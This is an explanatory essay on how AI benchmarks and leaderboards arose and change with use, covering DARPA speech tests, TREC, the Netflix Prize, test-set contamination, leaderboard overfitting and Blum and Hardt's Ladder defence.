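# How AI benchmarks and leaderboards shape research and change with use

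## What benchmarks and leaderboards are, and how a dataset becomes one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a shared dataset and scoring rule that a research community uses to compare systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a benchmark. Researchers have passed test data between laboratories since the 1960s. The practice spread after the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted the common task framework, in which many teams work on one defined task with shared data and a fixed measure of success. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, describes benchmarking as central to machine learning's research culture.

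Benchmarks are now used well beyond research papers. Companies quote scores when they release and market a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies. People outside the field therefore also have reason to care how a popular benchmark affects the research around it, and whether its scores still mean the same thing after years of use.

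### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a university laboratory collects 1,000 photographs of garden birds, and an ornithologist labels each with one of ten species. The labelled photographs are the dataset, and the task is to name the species in a photograph. The laboratory publishes 800 of them as a training set, which other teams' programs can learn from, and keeps the other 200 as a held-out test set, used only for scoring. The division matters because a program that merely stored all 1,000 photographs with their labels would get every one right but could not name the species in a new photograph.

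The metric is the rule that turns a program's answers into a number. Here it is accuracy, the share of the 200 test photographs that the program names correctly, so a program with 150 right answers scores 75%. If the laboratory posts every team's score on a web page in descending order, it has a leaderboard. The top score, the best that anyone has reported so far, is called the state of the art, or SOTA. With 200 photographs and an accuracy near 75%, chance in which photographs are in the test set typically moves a score by about three percentage points (the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031), so a new record of 76% may be due to chance alone.

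Much of the later literature takes its definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a benchmark as a particular combination of data and metric that represents one or more tasks or abilities and is "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. By this definition, the laboratory has only a dataset and a metric on the day it publishes its photographs, and the bird test becomes a benchmark when other teams start to compare their programs on it. In everyday usage, researchers often call a new test a benchmark from the day of its release. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) instead list four components: a prediction problem, a dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. They do not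 list adoption by a community, a difference that foreshadows a disagreement about how much a test's history matters.

### From dataset to benchmark

The change is usually informal. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes its usual course, drawing on a history of ImageNet, the image collection that became the standard test in computer vision. In the bird example, a team with a new method needs data to try it on and picks the bird photographs because they are free and easy to download. The method scores 85%, and the paper attracts many citations. The next team, with a rival method, has to show a higher score on the same 200 photographs, since otherwise nobody can tell which method is better. Reviewers come to expect the score, and after a few years a paper without it looks incomplete, even if another test would suit the method better.

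By then the many citations make the dataset look reliable, although no one may have checked the photographs since the first team downloaded them. Orr and Kang call this "peer-washing". Researchers who build a better test still have to report results on the old one too, so the old one stays in use. A dataset can also become the usual test for a task its makers never had in mind. For example, researchers commonly use data collected for product recommendation to measure how well programs detect sentiment in written reviews.

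An early case shows what a community gains from a shared dataset and what it overlooks. Around 1960, several American laboratories were building programs to recognise handwritten characters, and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method was 78.4% accurate according to its inventors, but 19.6% accurate when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it on their own data. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who would pay for duplication and shipping. He described the data as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and wrote that a proper one should be better thought out, but the laboratories used it anyway. Bledsoe, one of the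 inventors of the method that had scored 19.6%, then trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of a held-out test set.

Most datasets never become widely used benchmarks. Ott and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found that research concentrates on a fairly small number of datasets while many others fail to find users. Quality does not obviously decide which ones succeed. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 tests of language-model safety and found that the more cited ones had better-known authors and code that ran without repairs, but not better-written code. This is a correlation in a small group of tests, but it fits Orr and Kang's account, in which convenience and reputation strongly influence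 which datasets researchers adopt.

### How a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. If most of the robins in the bird photographs stand on snow, a program can score well by detecting snow. Eriksson and colleagues retell a similar medical case, in which an image classifier appeared to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but was detecting the chest drains that doctors had already inserted to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

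Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If someone posts the 200 held-out bird photographs with their labels online, and a company then trains a model on web data, the model may simply reproduce the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor found signs of this in 2023 in OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It regularly solved easy problems that Codeforces, a programming contest site, had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later.

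Overfitting to the test means gains on a particular test set that do not carry over to new examples of the same task. It can happen without cheating. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, explains that a community uses a test set many times even if each team uses it only once, and the top program may be the one that happens to suit those particular items. In the bird test, if 100 teams submit programs that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their mistakes are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 82% on average. Real programs tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

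A test is saturated when the top systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If ten programs each correctly identify the bird in 198 or 199 of 200 photographs, their ranking may depend on a single mislabelled photograph. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for years to test new methods, is saturated. The best accuracy is about 99.87%, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

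Drift is a change in what a score indicates, caused by changes in the data, the task, the systems or the users. The bird photographs may come from cameras on tripods, while people now use bird-naming programs with blurred phone pictures. Systems also change. Eriksson and colleagues note that several well-known language tests were designed before models took instructions in conversation, so their designers could not have allowed for it.

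### Measures as targets

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that measuring something changes how people behave. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attributes the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. At first, a high score on the bird test reflects skill at recognising birds, because nobody has a reason to seek the score for its own sake. Once publication or money depends on the score, teams look for any way to raise it, and some of the easiest ways involve no extra skill. But Strathern's "ceases" is too strong as a general rule, because a gain in skill also raises the score. Researchers have to check each test to find out how much of an improvement is real.

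The best-known study of how people react to being ranked is by two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who examined how the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* affected law schools. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) defines reactivity as people changing their behaviour because someone is evaluating them. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), a shorter account, describes how the schools changed. Many moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high admission test scores, because the average score of the incoming class counted in the ranking. Many also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for staff at other schools, who might be filling in the magazine's reputation survey. Careers officers spent less time giving advice and more time tracking down every graduate's job status. Some schools temporarily placed admitted students with low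 test scores in part-time or night programmes to look more selective.

These changes differ in kind. Putting students in a night programme changes only the number, whereas the shift in scholarships changed who could afford to attend. Both kinds of change also occur in benchmarking. A team can train its program on leaked test photographs, or it can honestly spend three years on ten species of garden bird when it might have worked on something else. The comparison is limited, because law schools supplied many of the figures in their own ranking, while a held-out test set leaves less room for that sort of manipulation if the organisers keep it secret. Espeland and Sauder thought business schools had more freedom than law schools because half a dozen publications ranked them and each school could stress the ranking that suited it. In AI this freedom has a drawback, because where several benchmarks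 coexist, researchers can report the ones on which their own model happens to do well.

### Three claims about benchmarks as social objects

The idea that benchmarks are social as well as technical objects combines at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A shared test changes what people work on, and sponsors have often counted on this. The US government put more than $6.5 million into a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. A test can also change which methods people use. Raji and colleagues cite chess, which in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves and give less attention to other problems and approaches. It is hard to know what people would have done without the benchmark. Cheaper computers or a better idea might also change a field's direction,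 so a change after a benchmark appears does not establish that the benchmark caused it.

Working to raise a benchmark score changes what the score indicates. Suppose the record on the bird test rises from 75% to 95% over five years. Part of the rise may come from better image recognition in general, and part from tuning to the test's ten species and 200 photographs. Researchers can check by collecting new photographs with the original procedure and running the old programs on them. If the scores drop but the programs stay in the same order, the leaderboard still identifies the better program; if the order also changes, the leaderboard had stopped measuring what it once did.

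Different communities may read the same score differently. To a researcher, 95% on the bird test may be a sign that a method learns well from few examples. A company may advertise the score, and a regulator may want to know whether the program will mistake a protected species for a common one. Eriksson and colleagues find that incentives differ widely among academics, who may care mainly about developing methods, companies with a product to sell, and regulators, who answer for the consequences. But showing that these groups also read scores differently would require cases in which they drew different conclusions from the same number.

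### The benchmark as a measuring instrument

There is a good case that this social history has no bearing on whether a benchmark measures well. A thermometer that a laboratory bought because it was cheap, and kept out of habit, is no less accurate for that. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who compare benchmarks to psychological and educational tests, give the idea of a benchmark as an instrument a precise form. What a test yields is the average error on its items,

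R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the program, n the number of test photographs, xᵢ a photograph, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ a penalty of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all photographs of the same kind. The first is a sound estimate of the second if the test photographs are independent of the program, if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. The reasons why the laboratory chose garden birds, or why other teams took up the test, appear nowhere in the calculation.

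A page on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* sums up the record of benchmarks: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set from new images after years of competition, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed intact.

But the argument justifies a new test better than one that has been in use for some time. Popularity threatens the first condition, independence, because each team learns from the published results of earlier ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a threat to the measurement and largely leave the social role of benchmarks for a separate account. They also hold that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, and bolder conclusions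 need more of them. "This program will name about three quarters of such photographs" needs little beyond the three conditions, while "This program can recognise birds" needs much more, including reasons to think that ten species and one style of photograph can represent the rest. On this view, validity depends partly on whether a researcher, a company or a regulator is using the score, because each needs different assumptions to be true.

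In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) reject the view that benchmarks are neutral instruments for a different reason. Drawing on the history of IQ tests, they argue that values enter when someone decides which tasks matter enough to test and which kinds of validity to demand. No measurement can settle whether garden birds deserve a benchmark more than crop diseases do, or whether success on fresh photographs is enough without a trial outdoors. These choices don't make the bird test inaccurate, but they affect where a field puts its effort. They also describe a feedback loop in which benchmarks and particular types of model reinforce each other, so that a test that suits programs trained on very many photographs draws more people to such programs, and switching to another approach becomes harder.

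## Government speech recognition tests and the origin of the common task

In the 1960s, anyone could order a copy of the punch cards that Highleyman and Kamentsky made at Bell Labs. This gave researchers shared data, but nobody set a deadline, specified how to divide the cards or checked the results. When a published method did far worse on the cards than its inventors had reported, the original study might have used easy samples, or the new one might have reproduced the method incorrectly. Readers could rarely tell which, because published papers were often vague about the source and quality of their data, as Highleyman complained in a passage that Orr and Kang quote. More than two decades later, a US government programme set up a far more deliberate standard for speech recognition.

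### Pierce's letter and the loss of funding

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's attraction for funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and its researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wanted research to produce "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Pierce was influential and had already written a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academies in 1966. His criticism largely ended American funding for computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on 45 interviews.

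Outside speech research, DARPA gave a few elite AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. An early director of its computing work had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" As late as the 1980s, some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for, so at meetings they watched whether a speaker seemed nervous and how the other grant holders reacted. This arrangement depended on trust in the researchers, and speech researchers had lost that trust.

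In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Laboratories would transcribe recordings that were new to their systems, the laboratory with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every laboratory would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, took up the idea and organised the first competition in 1987, as part of a speech programme that began in 1986. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the proposal, while most other accounts mention only Wayne.

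### How the tests worked

In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), the linguist Mark Liberman, who had worked at Bell Labs, includes open competition in a common task, along with shared data and a fixed metric. The speech tests also needed detailed rules, because small differences in conditions can make transcription much easier.

DARPA began by defining the task, which was to transcribe continuous speech, without artificial pauses between words. The speech came from Resource Management, a collection of spoken queries about naval ships. In the speaker-dependent version, a system learned from recordings of the people it would later transcribe. In the speaker-independent version, it had to transcribe people whose recordings it had not learned from. Under the test specification kept by the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive at the University of Pennsylvania,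 speaker-dependent systems had 600 training sentences from each of 12 people, 7,200 in all. Speaker-independent systems could train on any recordings. In one condition, systems could not use a grammar, so they had to allow for any word following any other.

Texas Instruments recorded the Resource Management data, and the National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) sent portions to the competing laboratories for training. It sent the test sentences separately, in the last week of February 1987, for a meeting in March. Because the laboratories ran their own systems on these sentences, the short interval was an important safeguard against tuning a system to the test.

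DARPA also paid for TIMIT, a more general collection named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, describes it. TIMIT contains about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 people, already divided into training and test portions. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. The speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. About 70% were men, and the documentation classed 578 as white and 26 as black. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or unusual speech, but left those recordings off the disc. A low error rate on TIMIT was therefore evidence about a rather narrow group of speakers, even though the collection covered eight American dialect regions.

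The metric was word error rate. It counts three kinds of mistake, as Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, explains: substitutions (S), where the system writes a wrong word, deletions (D), where it leaves a word out, and insertions (I), where it adds one. With N as the number of words in the correct transcript, the formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

One TIMIT sentence reads "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which has 11 words. Suppose a system produces "she had a dark suit greasy wash water all the year". It has made one substitution ("a" for "your"), one deletion ("in") and one insertion ("the"), so the word error rate is 3/11, or about 27%. A scorer who compared the two sentences position by position would also mark "greasy", "wash", "water" and "all" wrong, so scoring software finds the alignment with the fewest mistakes. Because insertions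 count, the rate can exceed 100%.

The error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Dropping the first word of "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" reverses the meaning, but produces the same 10% error rate as dropping "oily". Koch and Peterson report that researchers knew the measure was crude. They accepted it because they could use it to compare any two systems, however different their designs.

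Common scoring software and procedures kept each laboratory from deciding for itself, say, whether "OK" and "okay" are the same word. For a round in February 1992, four groups (Carnegie Mellon University, Dragon Systems, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI) sent NIST 22 sets of results. They had agreed to submit them less than a week before the workshop where researchers would discuss them. DARPA repeated the tests on the Resource Management recordings, and the Linguistic Data Consortium documents several rounds, including those of March 1987, October 1987 and October 1989.

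### What the tests changed

In the first competition, Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules about speech, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This statistical model treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Koch and Peterson write that BBN's system was slightly more accurate in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively the following year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

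The 1987 result was weaker evidence than this account suggests, because the two systems did not transcribe the same sentences. In March BBN reported results for a speaker-dependent system on 100 sentences from four people. About a month later Carnegie Mellon reported results on another 100 sentences, from ten people. A small difference between their scores could easily have come from the speakers or the sentences. The larger second round is better evidence. By October 1989 Carnegie Mellon was itself entering SPHINX, a system based on hidden Markov models.

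It is harder to say how much of this change the tests caused. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, when computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train them well. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, recalled that linguists had dismissed the models as "dumb engineering". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in its summary of an article by Liberman and Wayne, credits DARPA's quantitative objectives, multiyear funding and common task method, along with growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power. The tests gave researchers a public reason to switch to statistical methods around the time those methods became practical.

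The tests also changed how laboratories worked from day to day. Researchers had resented the scheduled tests, and one compared them to being back in first grade. Yet people who had objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour", in the words of Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted in *Datasets*. They used data they had set aside, and could see at once whether a change to the program helped. Liberman compared the habit to gambling and called it addictive. Orr and Kang note that some laboratories joined the tests without any DARPA money, so funding cannot be the whole explanation. Frequent testing on the same data creates a statistical problem, which became clearer in later public competitions.

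Funders mainly got a graph of falling error rates. An official who couldn't assess a hidden Markov model could still see whether this year's systems made fewer mistakes than last year's, and could show the graph to the next sponsor. Laboratories got comparable results and a reason to explain their methods to rivals. Liberman (2018) argues in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* that AI's turn from hand-written rules to machine learning depended partly on new research communities, which spanned organisations and countries and grew out of shared data, shared evaluations and frequent meetings.

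Sponsors could learn less from the graph about their own uses of speech recognition. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes "Godfrey's Gap", a large difference that the researcher Jack Godfrey noticed between systems' performance in academic tests and on the tasks that government and industry wanted done. Lippmann found that, after a decade of tests, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

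### Did the tests restore funding or end it?

*Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, credits the tests with reviving the field. It argues that Wayne restarted funding for speech and language in the mid-1980s, and that no other sort of programme could have won support in America at the time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives almost the opposite account. In its account, the 1987 test showed that the leading AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and this failure "helped to usher in an AI winter", a 25-year period in which interest and money dried up.

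Quanta links to Koch and Peterson's history for the test, but they give a different order of events. They trace the AI winter to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Companies had promised too much, the programs failed outside narrow problems, and cheap personal computers drew customers away. By 1984, three years before the first speech test, the prominent AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky were warning about the limits of expert systems. According to Koch and Peterson, the winter gave DARPA room to experiment with benchmarking, and scarce funding made researchers more willing to accept it.

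Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two declines in funding. Funding for speech recognition dwindled after Pierce's letter and returned in the mid-1980s. Funding for AI in general was plentiful for much of the 1980s, when DARPA committed $1 billion to a computing initiative, but fell sharply late in the decade. For speech, the dates support Church, since DARPA had started the programme before the first test and enlarged the competition after it. His stronger claim, that nothing else could have won funding, is the judgement of someone who worked in the field and is difficult to check. The tests may well have damaged the reputation of rule-based AI, but other causes were enough to explain the collapse of expert systems.

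### From speech to text retrieval and machine learning

In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended the model to document search through an annual workshop series, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Each team's program searches the same collection for documents relevant to the same queries. Two common measures are precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the program returned. If a program returns 10 documents, 6 of them relevant, and the collection holds 12 relevant documents, its precision is 60% and its recall is 50%.

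Nobody can read a large collection in full to find those 12, so TREC's judges wait until the programs have run and assess only documents that at least one program returned. Church and Hestness point out that this makes recall hard to estimate, and that researchers commonly treat unjudged documents as wrong answers. If a new kind of search program later finds a relevant document that every original entrant missed, it gets no credit for that document. The longer people reuse such a collection, the more its scores may favour programs that resemble the original entrants.

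Information retrieval researchers had been using shared tests since the 1960s when TREC added government organisation and a fixed calendar. Evaluation practice changed more in computational linguistics, where few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s but almost all did a decade later.

Machine learning adopted only part of the model. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering a collection of datasets for download, and researchers soon used it to compare their programs with earlier ones. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the resulting practice of treating a dataset as a benchmark has been central to the field for decades. No sponsor set deadlines for Aha's collection, no neutral party scored the results, and users could see the answers to the test items. In those respects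 it was closer to Highleyman's punch cards than to Wayne's programme.

### Distrust, disputes and the present best score

The historian Theodore Porter has argued that people demand numbers where trust is weak. His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works. In Campolo's retelling, the engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis when political opponents and rival agencies challenged their judgement. They had no natural preference for it, but a calculation was easier to defend than an expert's opinion.

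Wayne's programme fits Porter's argument well. Pierce had accused the field of deceit, other government agencies remained sceptical, and the researchers disliked the tests that DARPA imposed. By contrast, AI researchers whom DARPA officials trusted had received large grants without such tests. But distrust between funders and researchers does not explain every shared test. Church and Hestness describe information retrieval as a small, close field in which almost everyone had once been a student, or a student's student, of Gerard Salton or Karen Spärck Jones, and its members took test results seriously long before TREC. Nor did a funder demand a shared test from the laboratories that ordered Highleyman's cards. Porter's argument explains why the speech tests were introduced better than it explains the hourly testing that followed.

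Campolo accepts much of Porter's argument and adds two hypotheses about how benchmarks affect research. The first is that they quiet theoretical disputes, because researchers who disagree about how language or intelligence works can still agree on which system scored higher. Some direct testimony comes from Church and Hestness, who recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to others, and now give more weight to the numbers. Similarly, a method that linguists scorned won the speech tests because it transcribed speech more accurately than rules based on their theories. This result did not show that the linguists were wrong about language. Church and Hestness also offer a rival explanation for the decline of the older theories. They suggest that each generation of researchers rebels against its teachers, so the field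 swings between theory and data about every 20 years.

Campolo also hypothesizes that benchmarks lead researchers to think of progress as the next small improvement on the current record, and to assume that such improvements will continue. Hourly testing did reward small improvements, but DARPA also set ambitious targets in advance, and the field moved beyond easy tasks. The six collections Lippmann compared range from isolated words with a vocabulary of ten to spontaneous conversation, and the largest vocabulary exceeds 65,000 words. Campolo would answer that harder tests only restart the same sequence of small improvements. Better evidence would be a record of what researchers expected at the time, or of projects they dropped because the next score would suffer. Church's recollections come closest to this. He helped found a workshop in 1993 to make room for data-driven research on language,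 and later wrote that it had succeeded so well that there was "no longer much room for anything else".

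## The Netflix Prize and the effect of repeated testing on a leaderboard

DARPA gave speech laboratories new test sentences shortly before each round, whereas Netflix scored every entry for the Netflix Prize on the same film ratings. The contest was open to anyone from October 2006 to July 2009, and each team could submit up to one entry a day. With so many entries, some scores could rise through luck or tuning alone, so Netflix kept a second set of scores hidden until the end.

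### How the contest worked

At the time, Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to predict how each customer would rate other films. The company's engineers were struggling to improve Cinematch, so Netflix offered $1 million for predictions at least 10% more accurate than the program's.

Entrants could download 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films and television series. Netflix also published 2,817,131 combinations of customer, title and date without the ratings, which teams had to predict. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), part of the winning team's documentation, explains that Netflix randomly divided these combinations into two halves. The score on one half, the quiz set, appeared on a public leaderboard. Only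 Netflix saw the score on the other half, the test set, which decided the winner. Teams did not know which ratings belonged to which half.

The measure was root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² ),

where pᵢ is the predicted number of stars, rᵢ the customer's actual rating and n the number of ratings. If a program is wrong by half a star on three films and by two stars on a fourth, its average error is 0.875 stars but its RMSE is about 1.09, because squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. Cinematch had an RMSE of about 0.951 on the quiz set, so a team needed 0.8563 there. The test set happened to be slightly harder. Cinematch's RMSE on it was 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012).

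Orr and Kang put participation at more than 50,000 people in about 40,000 teams. Sill (2010), a member of the runner-up team, counts 5,169 teams in the memoir *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. The larger figure may include teams that registered but never submitted predictions. Besides the prize money, the data attracted entrants, because few researchers outside companies had ever worked with so much.

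### Blending models and merging teams

Teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months and then almost stopped making progress. Netflix paid a yearly Progress Prize of $50,000, on condition that the winners published their methods, and several other teams published theirs voluntarily. One competitor, who called himself Simon Funk, described on his website how he had used matrix factorization, which became the contest's leading method. The technique gives each customer and each film a list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The program learns the numbers from the ratings. One of them might turn out to be high for teen comedies and low for old classics, even though nobody had labeled the films as either.

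The best scores came from blends, which are weighted combinations of many models' predictions. Blending helps when models make different mistakes. If two models are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions has an RMSE about 29% lower than either one's. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain is much smaller. Sill describes a model that used only the day of the week on which a customer rated a film. It was terrible by itself, but people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays, and adding the model improved a blend that had missed this pattern.

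Competitors therefore built models to improve the blend rather than to be as accurate as possible on their own. Töscher and colleagues trained each new model until it helped the blend most, even if its own error had begun to rise. At the California Institute of Technology, Yaser Abu-Mostafa used the contest as a class project. He graded each group of students by how much its algorithm improved the whole class's blend, because otherwise everyone might have chosen the same promising technique.

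The same reasoning applied to teams. A group far down the leaderboard could help a leading one if its models were different enough. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) attributes the partnerships between teams to the slowdown after 8%. One alliance, the Grand Prize Team, had an RMSE of 0.8655 when it formed and needed to lower it by another 0.0092. Its founders offered to keep a third of the million dollars and divide the rest among newcomers according to how much each improved the score, which made an improvement of 0.0001 worth about $7,000. Sill, who had left a hedge fund and was working alone, joined after his blending method improved the alliance's score by more than 0.0010.

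On 26 June 2009 a merger of three teams, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the threshold with 0.8558. Under the rules, everyone else had a month to respond. The Grand Prize Team merged with another coalition to form The Ensemble, which had 30 members and thousands of models and hid its progress until the day before the deadline. When the contest closed, The Ensemble led the public leaderboard by 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the hidden test set both teams scored 0.8567. Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, whose entry had arrived 20 minutes earlier.

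The winning entry's RMSE was 0.0013 worse on the test set than on the quiz set. Most of that gap came from harder ratings in the test set rather than from overfitting, since Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the quiz set, also did about 0.001 worse on the test set. After almost three years of feedback, the public quiz score was still a very good guide to the hidden test score.

### What Netflix used, and how its needs changed

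Netflix never put the winning system into service. In *Big & Personal*, an account from inside Netflix, Amatriain (2013) writes that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. He refers to "hundreds of predictive models" in the system, while Orr and Kang count 104 algorithms, joined by a neural network.

Netflix used two of the 107 algorithms combined in the entry that won the 2007 Progress Prize, after the contest's first year. One was matrix factorization and the other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network. Together they reached an RMSE of 0.88, which was about 7.5% better than Cinematch and about three quarters of the improvement Netflix had asked for. Netflix's engineers had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings, and both were still in use in 2013.

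Meanwhile, Netflix's business had changed. When the company posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. After it launched streaming in 2007, it could record when people started, paused or abandoned a video and what they watched next. Predicting what someone would choose and keep watching became more useful than predicting their star rating. Amatriain adds that recommendations had to be varied, partly because members of a household often share an account.

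The leaderboard still ranked teams by how well they predicted star ratings that customers had given between 1998 and 2005. The data, the metric and the 10% target had not changed since 2006, but a better score had become less useful to Netflix. This makes the prize an unusually clear example of drift, because the cause lay outside the test and did not involve leaked answers or overfitting.

Some of the mismatch existed from the start. Amatriain calls rating prediction a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to measure than the quality of recommendations. Star ratings are also noisy, since the same person may rate the same film differently on another day. He suggests this noise set a limit on accuracy quite close to the prize threshold, which might explain why the last small gains took so much work. Hastings, Netflix's chief executive, nonetheless called the contest "a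 big winner" for the company.

### Picking the best of many tries

As with the 100 equally good bird-naming programs, the best of many scores is partly due to luck, even when nobody has any skill. A hidden test set protects against this. Suppose 100 people fill in answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each sheet should score about 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 100 sheets will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 54%. On 1,000 fresh questions, that sheet's expected score is 50%.

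More tries make this worse, but slowly. The best of 10,000 random sheets would score about 56%. If people fix all k submissions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score on n questions differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The exponential term shrinks so fast that a slightly larger ε offsets many more submissions, so the largest error grows only like √(log k / n). The same arithmetic applies when a company privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

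### Using earlier scores to choose the next submission

Competitors usually revise their submissions after seeing each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this feedback without any knowledge of the subject. A competitor submits k random answer sheets, discards those that score below 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest.

Each remaining sheet is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random sheets and 1,000 questions, the best single sheet would score about 55%, but the majority vote would score about 71%, even though it would still score 50% on fresh questions. The error now grows like √(k/n), so four times as many submissions can roughly double it.

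Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that has hosted machine learning competitions since 2010. Like Netflix, Kaggle shows scores on a public part of the test data during a contest and ranks the final entries on a private part. The simulation used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack did not require knowing which labels were public. It produced a public score well above chance, but the final answers were still about 50% correct on the other 8,000 labels.

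### The Ladder algorithm

Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often teams could submit. Blum and Hardt instead proposed limiting what competitors learn from each submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses error rates, so lower is better. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.

1. The organiser starts with no record, so the first submission sets one.
2. When a new submission arrives, the program calculates its error on the public test data without displaying it.
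3. If the error is lower than the current record by more than the step size, the program rounds it to the nearest step, displays it and makes it the new record.
4. Otherwise the program displays the old record again.

Suppose a team's lowest error so far is 30%. If its next submission has an error of 29.3% or 45%, the leaderboard still shows 30%. If the error is 28.4%, the leaderboard shows 28%. The random sheets in the attack mostly differ by tiny amounts, so the attacker no longer learns which are slightly better than chance.

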